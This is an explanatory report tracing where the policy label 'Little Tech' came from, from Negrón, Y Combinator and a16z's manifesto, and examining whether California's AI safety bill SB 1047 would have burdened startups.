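# Where the policy label "Little Tech" came from

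## What does "Little Tech" mean, and what did "The Little Tech Agenda" say?

"Little Tech" is a name for technology startups. It plays on "Big Tech", the common name for the largest technology companies, usually Alphabet (the owner of Google), Amazon, Apple, Meta and Microsoft. The label entered American arguments over AI law in 2024. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz made it famous with "The Little Tech Agenda", a political manifesto its two founders published on 5 July that year. Y Combinator, a funder of very young startups, had used the phrase a month earlier, and a labour group had used it against startups in 2021.

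### The investors behind the label

Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz founded Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) in 2009. The firm backs companies from their first months until long after they have grown large. In April 2024 it announced that it had raised $7.2 billion for new investments, according to Business Insider's *America must love Little Tech too* (2024). Y Combinator (YC), an accelerator led by Garry Tan, focuses on small companies. It takes in four batches of startups a year, gives each company $500,000 and works closely with the founders for three months. In return, YC gets 7% of each company plus a further stake, which depends on the terms that later investors agree, as Nathoo explains in *The Y Combinator Deal*. YC has taken in over 5,000 companies since 2005, according to its *Press & Media* page.

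A venture capital firm raises a fund from outside investors and buys shares in young companies. The shares bring in cash only when the firm sells them, usually when a larger company takes over the startup or the startup lists on a stock market. When few such sales happen, little money is available for new funds. American venture firms raised $66.1 billion in 2025, down from $101.3 billion the year before. Axios' *Andreessen Horowitz raises $15 billion for new funds* (2026) attributes the drop mainly to a continued lack of listings and takeovers.

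Matt Perault, a16z's head of AI policy, said on the Technology Policy Institute's podcast *Little Tech, Big Challenges* (2025) that most of the companies the firm invests in fail. The returns from the rare successes have to cover everything else. A 7% stake in a company that sells for $1 billion is worth $70 million, minus any dilution from later funding rounds.

A venture investor therefore has reason to oppose anything that makes a very large sale less likely or less profitable, and the buyer may well be Google or Microsoft. Karpf (2024), in *The "Little Tech Agenda" is Just Self-Serving Nonsense*, argues that a16z opposes Big Tech only where it competes with the firm's startups, and is happy for Big Tech to buy those startups.

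"Big Tech" had meanwhile become a pejorative. By the spring of 2024 federal antitrust enforcers had monopoly cases pending against Google, Amazon, Apple and Meta, and the hostility was bipartisan. Hetzner (2024), in *Andreessen Horowitz founders endorse Trump*, credited JD Vance, whom Trump picked as his running mate that July, with "anti-big-tech credentials". a16z had already been using the term critically. Horowitz (2023), in *Politics and the Future*, announced that the firm's leaders would begin funding political candidates, and complained that Big Tech was well represented in Washington but cared more about "regulatory capture and preserving their monopolies". Horowitz concluded that technology startups "need a voice". The summary of Horowitz and Andreessen's April 2024 podcast, *Politics & the Future of Tech*, repeats the charge that Big Tech's political interests often conflict with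 a good technological future.

In December 2023 Horowitz still had no name for the other side beyond "technology startups". A short name like "Little Tech" helps a lobbyist who wants lighter rules for the technology industry sound like a spokesman for the companies Google might put out of business, rather than for Google itself.

### The argument of the agenda

*The Little Tech Agenda* (Andreessen and Horowitz, 2024) opens by defining the label: "Little Tech is our term for tech startups, as contrasted to Big Tech incumbents." An incumbent is a company already established in its market. "Our term" is accurate only in the sense that Andreessen and Horowitz use the term, because they did not invent it.

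"The Little Tech Agenda" says bad government policy is now "the #1 threat to Little Tech", but does not compare it with any other threat. The ranking fits poorly with Perault's description of the smallest companies in a16z's portfolio. He told the Technology Policy Institute that the existential question for their founders is whether they have a business that will survive at all.

"The Little Tech Agenda" makes a patriotic case for caring about startups. Andreessen and Horowitz argue that America led the twentieth century through technology, economic strength and military power, each of which strengthens the other two. They say startups have always led in technology, "from Edison and Ford to Hughes and Lockheed to SpaceX and Tesla", so whatever harms startups also harms the economy and the armed forces. New companies already face rivals with better-known brands, more customers and more money,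 and those rivals can also turn the government against them.

This last step is the argument from regulatory capture, in which established firms shape rules to protect themselves from competitors. Andreessen and Horowitz treat it as the late stage of a life cycle. A company begins as a startup, fights its way to dominance, and then tries to "pull the rope ladder up" by lobbying for laws that newcomers cannot cope with. They argue that this leads to monopolies and cartels, and then to stagnation. As evidence of stagnation, they say that productivity growth is lower than it was before the 1970s, despite fifty years of computers and the internet. They also argue that when growth is slow, one group can gain politically only what another loses.

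Perault argues that a rule that applies to every company can still favour the biggest, because compliance costs are harder for small companies to bear. Facebook's policy team had grown to hundreds of people by the time he left the company, while some firms in a16z's portfolio have no general counsel and the smallest may consist of a founder and an engineer. A law requiring one full-time compliance officer would barely change Facebook's headcount, but the two-person startup would have to increase its staff by half.

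That much is persuasive, but it doesn't show regulatory capture. Many rules burden small firms more, no matter who asked for them, and a legislature can often fix this by exempting companies below a certain size. Capture means that incumbents sought and got a rule in order to keep others out. To show it, Andreessen and Horowitz would need to identify a particular rule and a particular company that pushed for it, and they do neither. They don't name any Big Tech companies; Business Insider added Apple, Google and Meta as examples. Their "sure signs of regulatory capture" are soaring prices and stagnant quality in education, health care and housing, where the established interests are mostly not technology companies.

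### Grievances and proposals

The manifesto then turns to six complaints about the American government:

- Regulators use investigations, prosecutions and threats to hobble new industries such as blockchain, the shared-ledger technology behind cryptocurrencies.
- Regulators are getting the go-ahead to do the same to AI.
- Regulators press banks to cut off startups and founders they disfavour.
- Regulators stop big companies from buying startups.
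- The government as a customer, above all in defence and intelligence, favours big incumbents over startups.
- The government proposes to tax unrealised capital gains, meaning the rise in value of assets that the owner has not yet sold.

The complaint about defence purchasing best fits the manifesto's story about incumbents. Lockheed, one of its model startups, is now part of the largest American defence contractor, which supports the idea that startups grow into incumbents. The complaint about acquisitions conflicts with that story. A regulator that stops a Big Tech company from buying a startup may be preserving a future competitor, yet Andreessen and Horowitz favour allowing the sale. There is a reasonable argument for this, since founders and investors take risks partly in the hope of selling, but it would let Big Tech get bigger. The tax complaint is about owners and investors and has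 little to do with incumbents.

Only one of the six lines is about AI, although the label was later used in AI policy. Andreessen and Horowitz mention no AI law by name. Their specific complaints are about the federal government, and they leave out SB 1047, the AI safety bill then before California's legislature, whose opponents would use the label against it.

Andreessen and Horowitz also want regulatory reform in health care, education and housing to remove incumbents' protection. They want to rebuild American manufacturing around automation and AI, and to have new companies reinvent the defence industry with autonomous systems. They ask for environmental reform to make nuclear power easier to build, and for more high-skilled immigration so that foreign graduates of American universities can start companies in the United States. Their last proposal is a government-wide programme to help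 "US technology companies", which could include Google and Microsoft, succeed abroad against China and the European Union.

The list includes no measure to restrain how the largest technology companies treat smaller ones. An obvious one would have been a rule against self-preferencing, where a platform favours its own products over those of rivals that depend on it. Andreessen and Horowitz expect competition from startups to keep pressure on incumbents, and they mainly ask the government to stop helping those incumbents.

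"The Little Tech Agenda" ends its account of the firm's politics by sorting politicians into three kinds. a16z supports those who support Little Tech, opposes those who oppose it, and works "in good faith" with those in the middle who have concerns, regardless of their party or their positions on other issues. One example of this in practice is the firm's largest political gift at the time. Chapman and Allison (2024), in *Andreessen Horowitz founders the latest to stake Trump*, found that a16z had given $44 million to Fairshake, a political action committee that backs or opposes candidates according to their stance on cryptocurrency.

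### How little is Little Tech?

Andreessen and Horowitz do not say when a company stops being Little Tech, and they give no maximum revenue, headcount, valuation or age. Their examples include SpaceX and Tesla, which by July 2024 were among the most valuable companies in the world. The manifesto presents the two as proof of what startups can become, so Andreessen and Horowitz would not necessarily call them Little Tech today.

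In February 2025, the host of the Technology Policy Institute's podcast asked Perault to define "Little Tech", "because that's not a phrase that everybody knows about". He began with the founder and the engineer, then added that a16z also invests in later-stage companies, some with mature legal and policy teams. He still considered these companies distinct from Facebook, Microsoft or Google. This definition makes a company little by comparison with a handful of giants, so it covers almost every technology company.

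The firm's portfolio gives it a reason to leave the upper size limit of Little Tech undefined. In August 2026 a16z's fund for larger companies reached $8.5 billion. In *Expanding the a16z Growth Fund and Platform*, George and Raghuram (2026) give two examples of the growth they hope to support: Databricks, a data company, and SpaceX, which they describe as a global communications, data infrastructure and AI company. They do not use the words "Little Tech" there. Still, a firm that invests in companies of such different sizes can speak for "startups" and mean companies with very different abilities to bear the burden of a regulation. Whether a given law would hurt Little Tech therefore depends on which companies the speaker means.

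### The endorsement of Donald Trump

On 16 July 2024, eleven days after the manifesto appeared, Horowitz and Andreessen discussed it in a podcast episode, *Trump Vs. Biden*, and compared the two presidential candidates' policies towards Little Tech. Hetzner quoted Horowitz as saying, "For Little Tech, we think Donald Trump is actually the right choice." They based their endorsement on three of the six grievances: tax, AI and cryptocurrency.

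Andreessen called the tax proposal the "final straw". He said it would charge people worth more than $100 million 25% a year on unrealised gains. If a funding round lifted the paper value of a founder's shares from $100 million to $200 million, the founder would owe $25 million in cash without having sold anything, and would have to sell part of the company to pay. Andreessen predicted that nobody would then start a company when Google pays well in cash, and that venture capital would end. The threshold weakens the argument as a defence of Little Tech, because a founder who has just taken YC's $500,000 is far below it. Andreessen answered that the threshold would fall over time and the rate would rise.

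The founders said much more about AI than the manifesto, which gave it a single line. They criticized President Biden's executive order on AI, which Andreessen said would create an "OPEC of AI", after the oil exporters' cartel. Techdirt's *VC Bros Claimed They Backed Trump To Protect AI* (2026) quotes Horowitz complaining that White House officials believed only a few companies would ever be able to build large models and that startups would not matter. He said they had apparently never heard of distillation, a technique for training a cheaper model on the outputs of a more powerful one. The Little Tech position on AI depends on whether small companies can compete in building models, because rules written with a few giants in mind could shut out capable competitors but would do much less harm to companies that could not compete anyway.

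According to Hetzner, Andreessen also claimed that officials in the conversation had threatened to classify whole areas of mathematics as state secrets, as the government had once done with nuclear physics. Trump's platform, by contrast, promised to repeal the order, and the founders said they had confirmed the promise with Trump over dinner. They also accused the Securities and Exchange Commission, the federal regulator of financial markets, of trying to crush the cryptocurrency industry through case-by-case enforcement. Horowitz complained that the agency's chair had ignored at least half a dozen requests for a meeting, while describing a16z as perhaps the largest cryptocurrency investor in the world.

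The endorsement carried the label into the general press, where it still needed explaining. Chapman and Allison described "little tech" as the firm's nickname for the startup world. They reported that the planned donations to Trump would come from the two men personally, not from a16z. That distinction mattered again in October, when Horowitz told staff that he and his wife would make a "significant" donation to Kamala Harris, a friend of many years who had replaced Biden as the Democratic candidate. He added that the firm would not change its own position, because Harris had not yet said what her technology policies would be, according to *Ben Horowitz will donate to Harris campaign after Trump support* (Carson and McBride, 2024).

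## Who used the phrase first?

The earliest use of "Little Tech" found so far dates from November 2021, when Wilneida Negrón, writing for the labour group Coworker.org, used it to criticise startups whose software collects data on workers. The favourable sense, meaning startups that deserve to be heard in Washington, was in print by October 2023, nine months before "The Little Tech Agenda". Older examples may well exist, since anyone who had heard of Big Tech could have coined the phrase.

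### A critic's name for startups

Coworker.org hosts petitions and helps workers organise for changes at their employers. Negrón (2021), in *Little Tech Is Coming for Workers*, drew on a database of more than 550 products, most of them new to the workplace. She described an "ecosystem of tech products, companies, and investors we dub 'Little Tech'". Employers use these products at nearly every stage of a job, from hiring and background checks to productivity monitoring, benefits and retraining, and the products gather data on workers throughout. (The report itself gives only the year. The month comes from the web address of the file.)

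Negrón argued that this market weakens labour standards. She judged that most of the products lacked adequate safeguards against discrimination, and that some tools for managing workplace risk drew on prison and police records. Monitoring software could help employers detect and discourage union organising, and pay algorithms that workers cannot inspect could hide wage theft. She partly blamed investors, who were investing record sums in such companies too quickly to examine them properly.

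Negrón's definition of Little Tech covers those investors as well as the companies, so it includes venture capital firms that fund workplace software. By contrast, a16z presents itself as Little Tech's defender.

Negrón also warned lawmakers that bills aimed at Big Tech often apply only to companies above a certain size, which she called a "wait to get big" approach. Her example was the Algorithmic Accountability Act of 2019, a bill that would have covered companies with more than $50 million in yearly revenue. Argyle, a broker of employment data, had an estimated revenue of under $30 million, yet by her account it already held the employment records of 80% of gig workers. But the bill would also have covered any company with personal data on more than one million consumers, a limit Negrón misstated as 100 million people. Argyle would almost certainly have exceeded the actual limit, so the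 example is weaker than she thought.

Her general objection does not depend on Argyle. A company with few staff and little revenue can still affect millions of people, and a limit based on revenue alone would miss it.

### "Small tech" goes to Washington

The contrast between large and small technology companies was familiar in Washington before Negrón wrote. In January 2020, executives from Sonos, PopSockets, Tile and Basecamp complained to a House antitrust subcommittee about Google, Amazon, Facebook and Apple. Axios previewed the hearing under the headline *Small tech firms with Big Tech gripes* (2020), and Fox Business called the witnesses "small-tech executives" in *Small tech companies plead, 'Help us, Congress' against Big Tech*. David Barnett, founder of the phone-grip maker PopSockets, told Axios that Amazon could dictate terms because most of its young partners could not survive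 if they left.

Two years later, legislators had turned such complaints into bills. The American Innovation and Choice Online Act would have restricted self-preferencing by the largest platforms, and the Open App Markets Act would have made Apple and Google open their app stores to competition. In January 2022, more than 35 companies, including Yelp and Y Combinator, signed a letter supporting the first bill. Senator Amy Klobuchar's office called them "small and medium tech companies" in its *ICYMI* announcement. A Daily Dot article about the bill, apparently from February 2022, has "little tech" and "big tech" side by side in its web address. This suggests an editor had already paired the terms, although the article also uses "smaller companies".

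On 17 November 2022 several of the bills' supporters went to the White House. Axios' *Antitrust advocates push White House for lame-duck legislation* (2022) quotes a tweet by Tim Wu, then an antitrust adviser to President Biden, that listed five of the visitors. They were Garry Tan, who was about to take over at Y Combinator; Jeremy Stoppelman and Luther Lowe of Yelp; Eric Migicovsky of the messaging company Beeper; and Angela Hoover of the search engine Andi. Nearly a dozen officials took part, according to Bloomberg News' *Yelp CEO and Tech Execs Lobby White House to Urge Antitrust Push* (2022). The visitors wanted the Senate to vote on both bills before Republicans took control of the House in January. Tan told Bloomberg News that a senior official believed the bills had 60 votes, enough to pass the Senate, but the Senate never voted on either bill.

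Neither of these news stories contains the words "little tech", and nor does Wu's tweet. Eric Cortelessa came closest in the *TIME* article reproduced in Tech Oversight Project's *ICYMI* (2022), which says that the White House and members of Congress had met the leaders of "small tech" companies that week. The quotation marks are Cortelessa's. One of these companies, Yelp, had been on the stock market for ten years. The article also reports a complaint from Migicovsky, one of the visitors, that a small company with a breakthrough product would be "first to the market and first to the grave", because a platform could copy the product and rank its own version higher.

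### A memory of the meeting

The evidence that anybody said "little tech" at the White House comes from *Standing Up For Startups*, a video that Y Combinator made about eighteen months later and posted on YouTube on 13 June 2024. By then Lowe had become YC's head of public policy, and he and Tan were in Washington to lobby. In the video, one of the two men recalls going to the White House with the other, sitting in a meeting with Wu and "hearing for the first time the term little tech".

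It is not certain which of them is talking, because the transcript of Y Combinator's *Standing Up For Startups* identifies the voices only as two numbered speakers, and the numbering is unreliable. The video opens with a clip from an event on 22 May 2024, at which the moderator, Teresa Carlson, asks Tan what success on his trip would look like. The transcript attributes both her question and his answer to the same speaker.

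The passage about Wu appears under the other speaker label, in a long block that seems to mix two voices. Just before it, the speaker tells the other man that they met through his work at Yelp, and that he was one of the first people to "take me down" the "hallways of power". That must be Tan addressing Lowe, the Washington veteran of the pair. Tan told Carlson much the same story in The Economic Club of Washington, D.C.'s *Executive Conversation* (2024), saying he had first walked the Senate and the House with Lowe. The memory of Wu's meeting comes right after the "hallways of power" remark, so the easiest reading is that Tan is still talking.

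The speaker may still be Lowe. Later in the same block, someone goes through YC's legislative aims, which sounds like a policy chief briefing his boss, and the transcript does not mark where the speaker changes. If the memory is Tan's, he picked up "little tech" from someone else in the room, but if it is Lowe's, he may have heard it from Tan.

The unidentified speaker in the video does not say who used the phrase. Wu was there, but so were the other officials and guests, and he does not seem to have published his own account. The video is not enough evidence to credit him with coining the phrase.

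The date is also an inference, though a good one. SiliconANGLE's *White House antitrust adviser Tim Wu to depart next week* (2022) reported that Wu was due to leave the White House in the first week of January 2023. Lowe spent time with Tan on a trip to Congress in November 2022, according to Axios' *Y Combinator hires Yelp veteran to lead public policy*. When Carlson asked Tan in May 2024 how often he had been to Washington, Tan replied that this was probably his third visit. A second White House meeting attended by Tan, Lowe and Wu is therefore unlikely.

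The best alternative is a meeting on 19 January 2022 between White House officials and executives of smaller technology companies, including Yelp. Bose (2022) named Bruce Reed and Brian Deese as the officials present and did not mention Wu or Tan.

A memory is weaker evidence than a note made at the time. *TIME* printed "small tech" that week, and someone who had spent the spring of 2024 saying "little tech" could easily have misremembered the adjective.

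### From Y Combinator to a16z

The earliest friendly use found in print is from 7 October 2023, when Axios reported that Y Combinator had hired Lowe. Axios ended the article by telling readers to expect much more from "little tech" in Washington if Lowe did his job well. Lowe is a likely source of the phrase, because Axios had interviewed him for the article and he had been at the White House meeting recalled in the video. However, the quotation marks do not prove that he supplied it, since journalists also put them around phrases they invent.

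By 22 May 2024 Tan was using the phrase freely in public. Carlson introduced him to the Economic Club as one of the "small tech leaders" whom Washington seldom sees. Tan later recalled members of Congress asking why startup founders never visited them. He said they saw lots of other people who talked about technology, but "no little tech". He was paraphrasing the members, so "little tech" is probably his own wording. He used the phrase again, without defining it, when he worried "from the little tech angle" that a few companies would come to control AI models.

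Tan also listed some of the companies that YC had backed at the start, including Airbnb and DoorDash, which he saw as what little tech becomes when it succeeds. Negrón had left both out of her study as "smaller Big Tech companies".

Tan (2024) used the phrase on 3 June in *Why YC went to DC*. He said he had gone to Washington to "be the voice of little tech", which he described as "the emerging tech keeping our economy dynamic". He did not say where he had found the phrase.

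The video, released ten days later, explains the choice of phrase. One speaker likes the "nice dichotomy" it sets up over who has a voice in Washington, and adds that YC does not want companies to stay little forever. In another passage, a speaker who is almost certainly Tan calls little tech "sort of the perfect counter positioning to big tech", because he had been surprised by how much anger Big Tech now attracted. So Tan and Lowe openly valued the phrase as a lobbying tool from the beginning.

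Andreessen and Horowitz capitalized "Little Tech" and called it "our term" in their manifesto, published on 5 July 2024. Tan made a similar-sounding claim in his statement to a Senate antitrust subcommittee on 1 April 2025, *Testimony of Garry Tan* (2025), when he said he was there on behalf of "what I call 'little tech'".

| Date | Source | Use of the phrase |
|---|---|---|
| November 2021 | Negrón | "we dub 'Little Tech'", as a criticism |
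| 17 November 2022 (probable date) | White House meeting with Wu | Known only from a memory in the 2024 video |
| 7 October 2023 | Axios | "little tech", in quotation marks, on Lowe's move to YC |
| 22 May 2024 | The Economic Club of Washington, D.C. | Tan says it several times on stage |
| 3 June 2024 | Tan | "be the voice of little tech" |
| 13 June 2024 | Y Combinator | The video with the memory of Wu's meeting |
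| 5 July 2024 | Andreessen and Horowitz | "Little Tech is our term for tech startups" |
| 1 April 2025 | Tan | "what I call 'little tech'" |

### Borrowed, or coined more than once?

Only Negrón's "we dub" is a claim to have invented the phrase, since to dub something is to name it, though "our term" and "what I call" sound like claims too. Andreessen and Horowitz's "our term" may mean only that they use the phrase, and they don't say that they coined it.

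Tan's "what I call" probably served the same purpose for senators who might not have heard the phrase. If Tan is the man in the video who remembers Wu's meeting, he knew he had heard "Little Tech" from someone else. He could have meant "what I call" literally only if that man is Lowe, and even then Negrón had used "Little Tech" a year before the meeting.

Nothing connects the investors' use of "Little Tech" to Negrón's. Tan's post, Tan's testimony and the a16z manifesto all use the phrase as praise, while she used it as a warning, and none of them mentions her. Political groups do sometimes adopt an insult, but they usually say openly that they have done so.

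Several people could easily have coined the phrase separately. Americans already spoke of Big Oil and Big Pharma as well as Big Tech. "Big" has two everyday opposites, "small" and "little", and reporters had been using "small tech" since at least January 2020. Carlson and Tan used one each within minutes of each other, apparently without noticing. The Daily Dot's web address, which dates from a few months after Negrón's report and well before the meeting with Wu, may be another separate case.

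Borrowing is more plausible between Y Combinator and a16z. Tan was using the phrase in the same sense in Washington six weeks before the manifesto appeared. The manifesto also resembles what YC had been saying. Andreessen and Horowitz blame bad policy partly on the fact that startups "do not show up in Washington D.C." as big companies do, and Tan had told Carlson that "we actually do need to show up".

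Andreessen and Horowitz quote an "old Soviet joke" that politics is interested in you even if you are not interested in it. Y Combinator's *FTC Chair Lina Khan on AI regulation, startup acquisitions, and more* (2023) opens with a version that has "government" in place of "politics".

This evidence doesn't prove that a16z borrowed the name. The proverb is a common one, and Horowitz was already arguing in December 2023 that startups needed a voice, though he had no special name for them yet. But by the summer of 2024, people who did the same kind of lobbying were using the name, and a16z seems more likely to have picked it up than to have come up with it independently.

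a16z got the credit anyway. Karpf, attacking the manifesto in 2024, treated "Little Tech" as a term that the firm was launching, and predicted that before 2026 it would be "debuting yet another term" once this one failed to stick. But the term did stick, and Y Combinator held a "Little Tech Competition Summit" in Washington in April 2025. Even Gazetteer SF's report on that event, *Mr. Tan goes to Washington*, uses a16z's manifesto to set out much of the movement's case. The phrase has since spread beyond the two investors. Small companies can now join a Little Tech Association, which Silicon Florist's *Tired of Big Tech holding all of the power* presents as a way for them to unite against Big Tech.

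## How was the label used against SB 1047, and would the bill have reached small startups?

SB 1047 would have placed no duties on a small startup that adapted another company's AI model. Its opponents had a stronger argument that the bill would burden startups indirectly, because it might have made developers of the largest models reluctant to share them. The clearest use of "little tech" against the bill came from Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist. In its long letter about the bill, a16z referred only to "startups".

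### What the bill required

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. He wanted to prevent AI from causing disasters, which the bill called "critical harms". These included mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that caused at least $500 million in damage.

Most of the bill's duties fell on developers of "covered models", the most expensive AI models. The final text is in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), an entry in a database of AI laws. Before training a covered model, a developer had to secure it against theft, be able to shut it down and write a safety protocol. Before release, the developer had to test whether the model could cause a critical harm, and could not release it if the risk was unreasonable. From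 2026, the developer needed a yearly outside audit. A violation that caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety could bring a fine of up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training, or up to 30% for a repeat violation.

Wiener and his colleagues changed the definition of a covered model several times. The early versions applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 operations (individual arithmetic steps), and to any model likely to perform as well as one trained on that scale in 2024. MultiState's *California Narrows Its Model-Level AI Proposal* explains that critics feared the performance test would eventually catch small models. The 5 June version of the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024) dropped that test and covered a model only if its training used more than 10^26 operations and the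 computing power cost more than $100 million.

The rules for fine-tuning (training an existing model further on new data) took longer to settle. Under the 5 June version, anyone who fine-tuned a model using more than 25% of the computing power that originally trained it took over responsibility for the result. Two weeks later, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024) proposed a fixed threshold of 3 × 10^25 operations, with no minimum cost. The bill's final version added a minimum cost of $10 million.

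| Version | Training a new model | Fine-tuning a covered model |
|---|---|---|
| Before 5 June 2024 | Over 10^26 operations, or similar performance | No numerical limit |
| 5 June | Over 10^26 operations and over $100 million | Over 25% of the original computing power |
| Committee version, 18 June | Over 10^26 operations and over $100 million | At least 3 × 10^25 operations |
| Final | Over 10^26 operations and over $100 million | At least 3 × 10^25 operations and over $10 million |

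The dollar figures covered only computing power, at average cloud prices. Salaries and office rent did not count.

### The letters and Li's article

In June 2024 Y Combinator organised an open letter against the bill. More than 140 technology companies signed it, according to ITPro's *Lawmakers and startups lock horns over California AI legislation*. The signatories warned that the bill could hamper open-source AI and "undermine competition" (Silicon Republic, *Y Combinator rallies start-ups against California’s AI safety bill*, 2024). Anybody can download and modify open-source or "open" models, and many startups build on them because they are cheap.

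Wiener (2024) answered both investors on 1 July in *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z*. The passages he quoted from YC's letter don't contain the phrase "Little Tech", though the rest of the letter may. YC had claimed that developers could go to jail "simply for failing to anticipate misuse of their software", because the bill required them to certify their compliance under penalty of perjury. Wiener replied that perjury means knowingly lying under oath, so an honest mistake about a model's risks would not be perjury.

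Wiener also rejected the claim that the bill exposed startups to new lawsuits. Anyone harmed by a model could already sue its developer, large or small, under ordinary tort law. SB 1047 would let only the attorney general sue, and only over models that cost more than $100 million to train, which he said meant "only large labs, not startups". He complained that neither firm had sent him a detailed proposal for improving the bill.

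"The Little Tech Agenda" came out four days later. On 2 August, a16z's chief legal officer, Jaikumar Ramaswamy, replied to Wiener in a 14-page letter that never used the label "Little Tech". The letter did repeat the firm's argument that compliance costs would work "to the benefit of big tech" (Andreessen Horowitz, 2024).

On 6 August, Li (2024) wrote in *‘The Godmother of AI’ says California’s well-intended AI bill will harm* that the bill would hurt those already at a disadvantage to the tech giants: "the public sector, academia, and 'little tech.'" She did not define "little tech", and she gave more space to universities and open-source software than to startups. Nancy Pelosi and other members of Congress who opposed the bill sided with Li, according to Fortune (2024).

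### A startup with ten employees

Suppose a startup with ten employees spends $200,000 on computing power to adapt an open model for reading insurance claims. Under the bill's final text, the startup would count as a developer only if the open model was itself a covered model and the fine-tuning used more than 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million.

The startup would spend $200,000, which is 2% of the minimum cost, so it would have no duties as a developer, however powerful the model it adapted. If 10^26 operations cost $100 million, $200,000 buys 2 × 10^23, which is 1/150 of the computing limit. In any case, Wiener wrote in July 2024 that no publicly released model had yet used 10^26 operations, so the startup could not have found a covered model to adapt.

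The startup would therefore have needed no safety protocol, audit or compliance statement. Zvi Mowshowitz reached the same conclusion in *Guide to SB 1047* about companies below the limits, except for some whistleblower protections. Those would have mattered to the startup only if it was a contractor for a covered model's developer. It then could not have punished employees for telling the state about dangers.

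The June committee version would also have spared this startup, but with a weaker guarantee. Starting in 2027, a state agency could have changed the computing limit for fine-tuning, and there was no minimum cost to protect small companies if the agency lowered it. a16z was right to object to this. Two weeks after the firm's letter, Wiener fixed it by adding a $10 million minimum, which the *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* describes as permanent and beyond any agency's power to change.

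Other parts of Andreessen Horowitz's argument were wrong even about the earlier text. The firm claimed that anyone who modified a covered model "in any way" would be subject to the law, because the bill set no minimum for "covered model derivatives", such as modified copies. But the rules on derivatives extended the original developer's duties and did not make the person who modified the model a developer.

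The firm also warned that training at least three existing models had taken more than 3 × 10^25 operations. That threshold applied only to fine-tuning a model the bill already covered. The bill covered a new model only if its training took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million.

### Startups that grow

a16z had a stronger point about well-funded startups. The firm told Wiener that even early-stage AI companies "routinely" had training costs above $100 million, and that several in its own portfolio had raised more than that to pay for training. Its evidence was a newspaper article about how much money AI startups were raising. But the bill counted what a company spent on computing power for a single model, which can be much less than what it raised. Li's own startup, World Labs, had raised $230 million by the time of the veto, according to Fortune (2024). It would have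 had to spend more than 43% of that on computing power for one model before the bill applied.

A few young companies spend $100 million on a training run, and SB 1047 would have covered them. Wiener's statement that startups "are not" covered is true only if a company stops being a startup once it can afford such a run. a16z uses "startup" more broadly, so the two sides were partly arguing about different companies.

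Andreessen Horowitz also predicted that technical progress would bring many more startups under the bill. The firm cited an estimate that the computing power used to train AI models was growing 4.1-fold a year. At that rate, a developer using a tenth of the computing limit would reach it in about 20 months. The firm compared the bill to export controls from the 1990s, which restricted "supercomputers" less powerful than a modern smartphone.

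The comparison leaves out the $100 million condition. As computing gets cheaper, training a model with 10^26 operations will eventually cost less than $100 million, and the bill would no longer have covered such a model. The law-firm blog Inside Global Tech points out that, from 2027, the state agency could have changed the computing limit but not the dollar limit. The dollar limit would have risen with inflation. Unless the legislature passed another law, a growing startup would have come under the bill only by spending a very large sum on one model.

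### Would developers have stopped sharing their models?

The rule that spared the startup with ten employees left the original developer responsible for a model that someone else had cheaply modified. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection backed the bill but doubted that a developer could guarantee a model's safety after so much fine-tuning by other people, concluding, "It is not clear that this is possible." Its analysis cited OpenAI's statement that a model's behaviour starts to change after 50 to 100 training examples, or roughly 200,000 tokens (pieces of text). According to leaked figures, OpenAI had trained GPT-4 on 13 trillion tokens, about 65 million times as many.

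A company that publishes a model cannot supervise everyone who downloads it. If the company fears liability for what those people do, its safest course is to keep the model private, and startups that depend on free access then lose it. Mark Lemley, a Stanford law professor, said in Stanford Law School's *Is a “Rogue AI” Catastrophe Coming?* that it was "essentially impossible" for open-source developers to track changes to their code. He thought compliance would remain a significant burden after the bill was amended. His opinion is informed, but he offered no data on how developers would respond.

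Wiener replied that the large labs had already promised to do this kind of safety testing, and that the duty to shut down a model applied only to models the developer controlled. Li had warned that this "kill switch" would discourage people from building on programs that might later be deleted. Marcus objected in *Dear Fei-Fei* that the requirement did not apply to open models once the original developer no longer controlled them.

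Wiener and Marcus were right about the aim, but a16z had found a flaw in the wording. The June definition of a "full shutdown" limited the duty to copies and modified versions "controlled by a developer", but did not put the same limit on the covered model. The final text applied the limit to the covered model too.

The final text also reduced the legal risk of publishing a model. It dropped the penalty of perjury and required developers to take "reasonable care", where the June version had required "reasonable assurance" that a model would not pose an unreasonable risk. A harm counted only if the model had caused or "materially enabled" it. A cautious company might still have kept its model private.

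Neither side had good evidence of what developers would do. a16z's best example was Meta's announcement in July 2024 that it would not release a new version of its open Llama model in the European Union, which a16z blamed on European regulation. In that case a large company did withhold an open model, but under different rules and in only one region. a16z also cited Apple's delay of AI features in Europe. The article it relied on attributed that delay to Europe's "big tech law", and small companies had asked Congress to pass that kind of law in 2022.

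Wiener's main evidence was that California's technology industry had thrived despite the state's strict privacy law, but the industry's experience with that law is weak evidence about open AI models. SB 1047 never took effect, so nobody could observe how developers would have reacted to it.

### The large companies opposed it too

Most of the largest companies that took a public position on SB 1047 did not want it, as they should have if the bill had been a case of regulatory capture. TechRepublic's *Controversial California AI Law Moves Forward with Amendments from Anthropic* reported that Google and Meta expressed disapproval. Fortune (2024) reported that OpenAI, YC and a16z all criticized the bill and had registered lobbyists working on it. OpenAI argued that risks to national security were a matter for the federal government, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2024).

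Anthropic, which also builds some of the most powerful models, instead told the legislature in July that it would support the bill if Wiener amended it (Anthropic, 2024). It became more supportive after he accepted several of its proposals. Anthropic was shaping a rule that would apply to it, but its rivals below the limits would have had no duties under the bill.

Big Tech's opposition to SB 1047 counts against the idea that large companies were using the bill to keep startups out. It does not prove that the bill was harmless to startups, because a large company may oppose a rule that would hurt its smaller rivals even more.

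### Newsom's veto

The state Senate gave the bill final approval by 29 votes to 9, according to *Senator Wiener’s Landmark AI Bill Heads to the Governor*, from Senator Scott Wiener's office. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024.

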